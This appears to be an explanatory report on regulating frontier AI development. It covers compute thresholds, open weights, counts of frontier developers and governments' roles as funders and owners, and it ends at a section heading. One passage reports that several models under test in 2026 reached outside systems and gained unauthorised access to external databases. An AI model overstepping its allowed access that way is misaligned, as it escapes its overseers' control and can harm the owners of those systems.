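# Regulating AI development when many companies and states build frontier systems

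## What it means to regulate AI development

Regulation of AI development is the part of AI policy that covers how organisations build AI models, rather than how people later use them. It mainly concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies in several countries build these systems, and some governments fund the work, own part of it or supply the computers. Since 2023, the US federal government, several US states, the European Union and China have issued rules that affect AI development.

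Each of those rules has a limited reach. California can fine a company that does business there, but it has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou and none over a foreign defence ministry. US federal and EU rules reach further, though not everywhere. A government that builds AI itself also has to decide whether its rules cover its own programme. The question is what any one government's rules can achieve when many companies and states are building frontier systems.

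### Building a model and using one

Most of the AI law that people encounter in daily life governs how AI is used. When software influences the outcome of a job or loan application, or a chatbot answers a question about a rash, the law sets out what the employer, lender or clinic owes the person affected. US states have passed many such laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, mentions a Colorado statute that imposes a duty of care on those who develop or deploy algorithmic decision systems, and a Utah statute that requires chatbots in various applications to identify themselves as synthetic.

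Rules on development apply to the developer, whether or not a customer ever uses the model. Four common duties are to tell the government about a large training run, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft, and publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on the first three, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies heavily on published frameworks. The line between rules on development and rules on use is somewhat blurry, since Colorado's duty of care, for example, falls on developers too. A rough test that works in most cases is whether the duty would apply to a model that was never released. If it would, it is a rule on development.

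Governments could regulate how AI is used rather than how it is developed. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them mundane, and courts already know how to handle harms such as unfair loan decisions. Rules on development also impose burdens before anyone has been harmed. The Trump administration's policy reflects that objection. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

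But some harms can occur without any customer using the model. A thief who copies a model off the developer's servers gets it without the safeguards that surround the public version. A model that is good at breaking into computers can also do so during testing, and in 2026 several models under test did reach outside systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have gone from hypothetical to documented. Statutes on hiring or credit would not have applied to these incidents, because they involved no hiring or lending.

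Legislators deciding when to regulate AI face what Ziosi and her co-authors call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to address this by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk and giving public bodies some power to check those disclosures, so that later laws can draw on the evidence. Much depends on the checks, because the companies that supply the evidence have an interest in how it looks.

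### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Bommasani and colleagues use "foundation model" for a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can then be used in many applications. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model". A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time.

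The term "frontier model" is meant to cover whichever models are best at the time, so the models it covers keep changing. Bommasani and colleagues' examples for March 2025 came from eight companies, five American and three Chinese, and included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. By December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described frontier models that solve multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code, whereas two years earlier the public knew AI mainly for looking things up and making images. A statute needs a more stable definition, so each law sets its own, and these definitions differ.

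Many rules on AI development set thresholds using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. (FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.) *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Federal Register's text of Executive Order 14110, sets the general reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations and the threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model exactly at the model threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40 per cent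 of it the training would take about a month.

Regulators like to use compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But compute measures the effort put into a model, which is only loosely related to the model's ability. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools", which seems about right.

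The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse requests, log them or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently, because copies remain wherever people have downloaded them and a skilled user can train the safeguards out. Executive Order 14110 seems to have been written with this risk in mind. Its definition of a dangerous model included any model that a user could easily modify to show dangerous abilities, even if the version for end users had safeguards. For regulators, a model published in one country is in practice available in every country.

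### Where in a model's life a regulator can act

Governments can regulate AI development before a model exists by controlling the sale of the specialised chips that frontier training requires in large numbers. This gives them leverage even over developers they could never inspect. On 16 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

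A government can ask developers for notice of a training run, or go further and limit the run. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would allow CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models by agreement with developers) to limit how fast companies increase capabilities or what goes into developing a frontier model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think it the strongest of three serious frontier bills under consideration in early December 2026, but note that its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

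After training a model, a developer can use it internally for its own code and research before releasing it to the public. This stage is easy to overlook from outside. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test a model before internal use and again before release.

Drug regulators, for comparison, do much of their work at the point of release. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the June 2026 executive order, by contrast, a developer can choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before passing them to other trusted partners. Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits remain available after release. Bommasani and colleagues argue for a system of adverse event reporting, reasoning that even a perfect safety policy would not prevent every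 bad outcome.

Regulating at an earlier stage means acting with less knowledge of what the model can do, while regulating later leaves fewer remedies, and hardly any may remain for an open-weight model. The choice of stage also affects which developers a rule reaches. A chip rule affects any developer in the world that wants those chips. A release rule affects developers that want customers in the country that made the rule, but a developer that never releases anything, which might include a military laboratory, can escape it entirely.

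### The legal forms a rule can take

How long a rule lasts, and whether anyone has to obey it, depends on its legal form.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | They face the penalties that the statute sets, often fines |
| Agency regulation | A government department, under powers that a statute gives it | The department, by a new rule; the legislature; a court | They face fines, loss of licences or, in some fields, prosecution |
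| Executive order | The US president, in instructions to federal agencies | The same or a later president, without Congress; a court | Officials answer to the president; companies face a penalty only where some statute provides one |
| Voluntary commitment | A developer, alone or with others | The developer | They lose reputation, and perhaps official goodwill |
| Treaty | Two or more states | The parties together; one party, for itself, by withdrawing | They face protest, sanctions or retaliation from the other parties |

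An executive order affects companies only indirectly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 reached developers by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) notes, and he did not need a vote in Congress to do so. An order also cannot amend a statute. When Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the legal definition of AI in a 2020 act did not change, as the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains. Orders can also change direction within one presidency. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as the third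 major AI order of Trump's second term, after two that aimed to remove regulatory barriers and displace state AI laws.

Statutes last longer, partly because they are so hard to pass. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that an AI bill would still have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every seat is filled and everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

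A developer can abandon a voluntary commitment, though governments can put pressure on those who made it. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls on models, a team inside each company to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to the Hindustan Times it creates no statutory duties and names no penalties. Actual practice may be stricter, since Hashim and colleagues say that a licensing law would in effect formalise the way the Trump administration already handles releases. If they are right, that practice seems inconsistent with the June 2026 order, in which the White House expressly disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing.

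### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets reporting duties for developers of very large models.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force. Its duties for general-purpose models begin to apply a year later.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53. It has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi.
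- December 2025: The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs what the White House numbers Executive Order 14409, with voluntary government access to certain frontier models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (the owner of xAI) and Nvidia sign the White House accord.
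- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issues its interim rule on renting restricted chips abroad.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and the accord's signatories set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls.

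## How many frontier developers there are, and how concentrated they are

A count of frontier developers in 2026 could be two, four, seven or twelve, depending on the measure used and how close to the top a developer has to be. Published figures mostly use the compute that went into a model, how far the model is behind the best in the world, or its developer's share of the world's AI chips.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

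The main count by compute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its researchers checked recent releases from developers with enough hardware, then benchmark leaderboards (including two Chinese ones) and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. They did not count fine-tuned variants separately.

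Most leading developers do not disclose their training compute, so the researchers had to estimate it. If a developer discloses the number of parameters and the amount of training data, the standard rule is to count about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the hardware is known instead, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run gives an estimate.

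Neither route works for many closed models, so Epoch AI infers their compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested the method by estimating each known model's compute from the other models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the 10^25 threshold.

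Even this method does not suit reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 or video generators such as Google's Veo 2, so the researchers judged them by their output quality and their developers' resources. They label ten of the 33 entries speculative and only nine high-precision. They also name 22 other models that they think fell below the line but cannot rule out, and including all of these would bring the list to 55.

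Twelve developers built the 33 models. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Inflection, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) have two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each. American companies account for 26 of the models. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would remove Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco, leaving eight developers. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates that reach 10^26, the level in President Biden's 2023 order, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

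DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from this count, although Bommasani and colleagues named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model in March 2025. Epoch AI puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Any count by compute has the serious weakness of leaving out some of the developers that regulators worry about most.

The list is also out of date. Epoch AI's page still showed 33 models in late November 2026, but its newest entries date from around May 2025, and it lists Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as still in training. A separate Epoch AI table puts three later models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, above the threshold. The Qwen3-Max estimate is speculative, but if it is right, Alibaba brings the number of developers to 13. The number of models by December 2026 is almost certainly well above 33, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103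 and 306 by the end of 2028.

A relative threshold can keep a compute-based count from growing. Epoch AI's database, for example, defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This threshold rises as developers use more compute, but it fixes the number of places at ten, so it cannot show whether the frontier is getting more crowded.

### Distance from the best model

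Measuring ability directly brings DeepSeek and Alibaba back in. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a point is worth a little under a month of progress at the frontier. These are scores from Epoch AI's table of May 2026:

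| Developer | Country | Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | April 2026 | 150.2 |
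| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 |

At least four developers, all American, were within five points of the top score, and at least seven were within ten. The order of close scores is uncertain. Even the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (about 156 to 167) and Kimi K2.6 (about 148 to 159) overlap slightly.

The models have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that by mid-November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores. In early September, the company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on its own index, with Meta the third-ranked developer. The agreement between two separately built indexes is reassuring, though both rely on benchmarks and could share their faults.

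Models usually hold the top spot only briefly. GPT-4 ranked first on the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Frontier development is therefore concentrated among a few developers that keep overtaking one another, rather than monopolized by one.

In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), which covers Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives the performance gap between the two countries' best models as only 2.7 per cent.

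These two findings are compatible. In the table above, GPT-5.5 Pro is less than 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, or about 5 per cent of its score, but the frontier takes six to seven months to rise that far. Percentages mean little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. Measuring the gap in months is more useful to a regulator because it indicates how long only the developers that first reached a newly dangerous ability are likely to have it.

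The strongest open-weight models now come largely from Chinese developers, so the lag for open models overlaps heavily with the lag for Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the strongest open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months and 7 points. The four-month average covers a different period from the seven-month average for Chinese models, so the difference between them doesn't show that open models are ahead of Chinese ones.

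The four-month figure is also puzzling, because the frontier normally takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points. The likely explanation is that a lag in time and a gap in score measure different things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score. On the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. An open model can therefore reach a score only a few months after a closed model did and still be far below a leader that has just jumped ahead.

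Public benchmarks probably also understate how far the followers trail the leaders. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also points to a larger gap on cyber abilities, reporting a lag of six to seven months for open-weight models as of October 2026. Half a year therefore seems a safer working figure than four months for cyber abilities, which worry governments most at present.

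### Who uses the computing power

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates in that unit for five American developers at the end of 2025. The totals cover research, training and inference (running finished models for customers).

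OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts gigawatts into a number of chips, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling and the power each one draws, and checks the result against OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025. The two methods are mostly independent and gave very close results, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on power and 1.64 million based on spending.

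Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives xAI the narrowest range of its five estimates, because the company mostly uses two well-documented data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. Anthropic's estimate is less certain, since it depends largely on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using more of Amazon's and Google's chips. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI laboratory's computing from the rest of the company's, since both also use AI chips to choose advertisements and Google rents them to customers.

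Epoch AI gives two estimates of the world total, based on different assumptions about how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The last two columns divide the September estimates by these two running totals to give shares.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
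|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI concluded in May that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September figures fit that conclusion if installation takes about three months, but if it takes six, the five's share is roughly half. Either way, much of the world's AI hardware is used for other things, such as recommending Instagram posts, generating video, or running open-weight models and those of smaller developers.

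OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, some of which also compete with them. According to Epoch AI, Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth.

No Chinese developer appears in these estimates. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that this mostly reflects the state of its research, because its staff know the American industry better, but it believes the five had more compute than any other developer in 2025 and 2026.

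### What "dozens" is true of

Put side by side, the measures give these numbers of developers:

| Measure | Date | Developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model above 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 12 | Epoch AI |
| At least one model above 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 8 | Epoch AI |
| A numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Within 10 ECI points of the best model | May 2026 | At least 7 | Epoch AI |
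| Within 5 ECI points of the best model | May 2026 | At least 4 | Epoch AI |
| Makers of the two top models on the ECI | November 2026 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| More than half a million H100-equivalents in use | End of 2025 | At least 5 | Epoch AI |

Dozens of models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Looser definitions also give dozens of models. The AI Index, for example, counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global. But no measure here gives dozens of frontier developers, let alone dozens of states. Of the twelve developers on the compute list, only Aramco is majority state-owned.

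Dozens of organisations could probably train a model using more than 10^25 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, the least precise arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 1,500 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each, roughly the price in 2024, would cost about $7 million, or twice that with more precise 16-bit arithmetic. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to the cost, but many companies, universities and governments could afford a sum of that order. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had over a thousand times as many chips as such a training run would need.

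### What concentrates the frontier

The main cause of concentration is the cost of staying at the frontier, which is far greater than the cost of one training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of this money pays for serving customers. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which are not included in a count of the operations used to train a finished model.

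Commercial success also gives leading developers more money to spend on computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company used its growing income and funding to sign large new contracts for chips. Developers that are behind have much less to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

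Competition for chips and data centres adds to the concentration, since large buyers can outbid smaller ones. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of a roughly 30 per cent rise in rental prices in early 2026. xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, another, larger frontier developer, for up to $15 billion a year. Chinese developers also face US export controls. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, had only 7 per cent of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

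If these trends continued, the share of the top two would rise quickly. In an illustrative case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. The same analysis gives a reason to doubt this outcome. Once the leaders use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry can make more, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1 per cent of world output.

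### What disperses it

Open weights are the most direct way to spread AI capability, but they spread the use of models much more than their development. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.6 gets a model that was about half a year behind the frontier in spring 2026, without paying for its training. Many more people can therefore run and modify a strong model, but this does not make them frontier developers, and the next model still has to come from someone who can afford to train it.

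Falling compute requirements do more to add developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and gives the model a score of 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150, and a speculative estimate puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times as much. Part of the reduction comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Training it on the same data with all its parameters active would have taken about eleven times as much compute, well over 10^25 operations.

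Such savings lower the price of reaching a given level of ability. They do less to help a developer take the lead, because the current leaders can use the same methods with far more chips. That may be why the number of models above a fixed threshold can rise steeply while only a handful of developers stay near the top.

Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves them some of the work of discovering what good answers look like. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese and open-model companies can use distillation to keep up. Followers stay a few months behind the leaders without passing them, and they do relatively better on public tests than on private ones. We would expect this pattern if distillation mattered a lot, but published research and skilled engineers could produce much the same one,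 so we can't tell from these figures how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

Developers that could not raise enough from investors or customers can also enter the field with state money. Aramco's place on the compute list suggests that a rich state-owned company can train a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations. But its model only just passed the threshold, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and used about a fortieth of the compute of Grok-3. No state-owned developer is yet among the leaders on the capability indexes.

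## Governments as builders of frontier AI

Many governments help build AI models, although no state-owned developer is among the leaders. A government can pay a developer, own shares in it, supply its computers, buy its products or run the laboratory itself. Each role gives it a different kind of control, and one government often has several roles. South Korea has taken on most of them since mid-2025.

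### Funding: South Korea's national contest

In June 2025 South Korea launched a contest among companies to build large AI models from scratch. That August the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams and promised them AI chips and other help (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). The target is about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's top systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

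The ministry evaluates the models in stages and removes the weaker teams. It removed teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Motif Technologies, a small company, joined in February, but the ministry removed it in August, leaving Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research.

Motif had by far the best result on international tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But that index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points, with 15 for a Korean benchmark, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user ratings. Motif lost, which the ministry attributed to low usability. The experts praised Upstage for connecting its model to a Korean web portal and for using Korean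 chips. Those are sensible aims for a national programme, but they are different from reaching the frontier.

The target was out of reach by then. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists three American models at 61 to 63 on the same index and calculates that the Korean teams would have needed more than 57. (95 per cent of the top score would be nearly 60.) Motif's 47 was below the 51 that GPT-5.4, a model from about March, had scored in June. The index shifts a little between editions, but even the best Korean model was probably at least five months behind in August, and the models still in the contest were further behind.

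Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung has defended the contest, telling reporters that it helped a Korean model reach third place globally in Artificial Analysis's rankings. He may have meant third among countries or companies, since those three American scores rule out third among all models.

India also pays private developers. In March 2024, its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, much of it to make chips cheaper for companies and researchers.

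### Owning shares: Korea's second programme and DeepSeek

The Korean ministry responded to the widening gap by planning a second programme, in which the state becomes a shareholder. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity and that participating companies must match it. The ministry plans to choose a lead developer by tender, perhaps in February, and to begin in March 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The original contest continues alongside the new programme, and *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes doubts about how the ministry will divide the work between the two.

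The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports 4.6 trillion won for AI chips, data and talent, but doesn't list the frontier programme separately. Seo (2026) reported for iNews24 that the September proposal had 3.85 trillion won for chips, 800 billion for training data and 25 billion for talent. The total is almost the same, so parliament seems to have approved the programme nearly intact.

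The Korean state's investment is large for a government but modest for a frontier AI developer. It would cover about a month of Anthropic's computing costs at the rate the company was spending in the third quarter of 2026, or about two months with the matching private money.

The Chinese state has bought into DeepSeek, a developer that already has strong models. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported that China set up a national AI investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in January 2025. The fund invested about one billion yuan in DeepSeek when the company raised its first outside money in mid-2026, according to press reports summarised in Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round*. At a valuation of just over $50 billion, that would buy around 0.3 per cent of the company.

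The terms of the state fund's investment in DeepSeek matter more than its size. Other investors had to invest through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no voting rights and no option to sell for five years. The state fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and could sell at any time, according to the trade publication Capacity. These terms come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify them.

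More state money went into DeepSeek's second funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used company registration records to identify the investors behind a vehicle that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, supplied about 7.7 per cent of the vehicle's money. That gives it roughly 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek, worth some 8 billion yuan at the new valuation. China Telecom, another state-owned company, invested too. The two largest contributors were affiliates of Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, and both companies are private.

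DeepSeek is state-backed only in a loose sense, since its founder still controls it. But the Chinese government can direct a developer without owning shares in it. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 China's economic planning body told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance. A regulator that measured state control by shareholdings would miss this kind of instruction.

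The announced totals for Chinese state funds are a poor guide to how much money reaches frontier developers. According to the journalist Scott Nover, a "guidance fund" that officials announced in March 2025 is supposed to raise $138 billion for several technologies over 20 years, with money from local governments and private firms. Central state-owned companies launched a 51 billion yuan fund that October, which Caixin Global (2025) describes as covering aerospace as well as AI. City governments have funds too. Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan fund uses a small public investment to attract private money to models for particular industries (Song, 2026, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*). Adding these totals would count money that nobody has raised yet and money for things other than AI.

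### Owning the computers

A government that owns the chips can decide who trains a model and for how long. In August 2026 the Korean ministry said it would raise its support for the remaining contest teams from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. The frontier programme would add 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Even if each of those were as powerful as ten H100s, together they would equal 100,000 H100s, about 6 per cent of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

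Public and private computing overlap in Korea. SK Telecom built a private cluster called Haein, and the company says in *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) that the government's contest uses it. SK Telecom is also a contestant.

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model they trained without a large company on the public centre's Alps supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about one seventieth of the estimate for Grok-3.

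Two bigger plans would greatly expand public computing, although neither is mainly a plan for one frontier model. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a 20-billion-euro fund for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which directs the US Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. Its purpose is scientific discovery, and it relies partly on private companies' models and chips.

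### Buying the product

The Korean state is also becoming a big customer. Through its "AI for Everyone" programme, it will spend 250 billion won (about $190 million) in 2027 to give the whole population chatbots and agents built on Korean models. In August it chose three consortia to run the service, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. Seo reports that the money will pay to rent about 2,000 B200 chips, which the ministry expects to serve ten million people a day. That is about twice as many chips as the state lends to the contest teams for building models.

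The best-known military example is from July 2025, when the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic received the full amount in one year, it would be under 1 per cent of the company's $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026. A government that buys on this scale gets access to the world's best models, but it isn't the developers' main customer and can't count on its purchases to change what they do.

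### Running the laboratory

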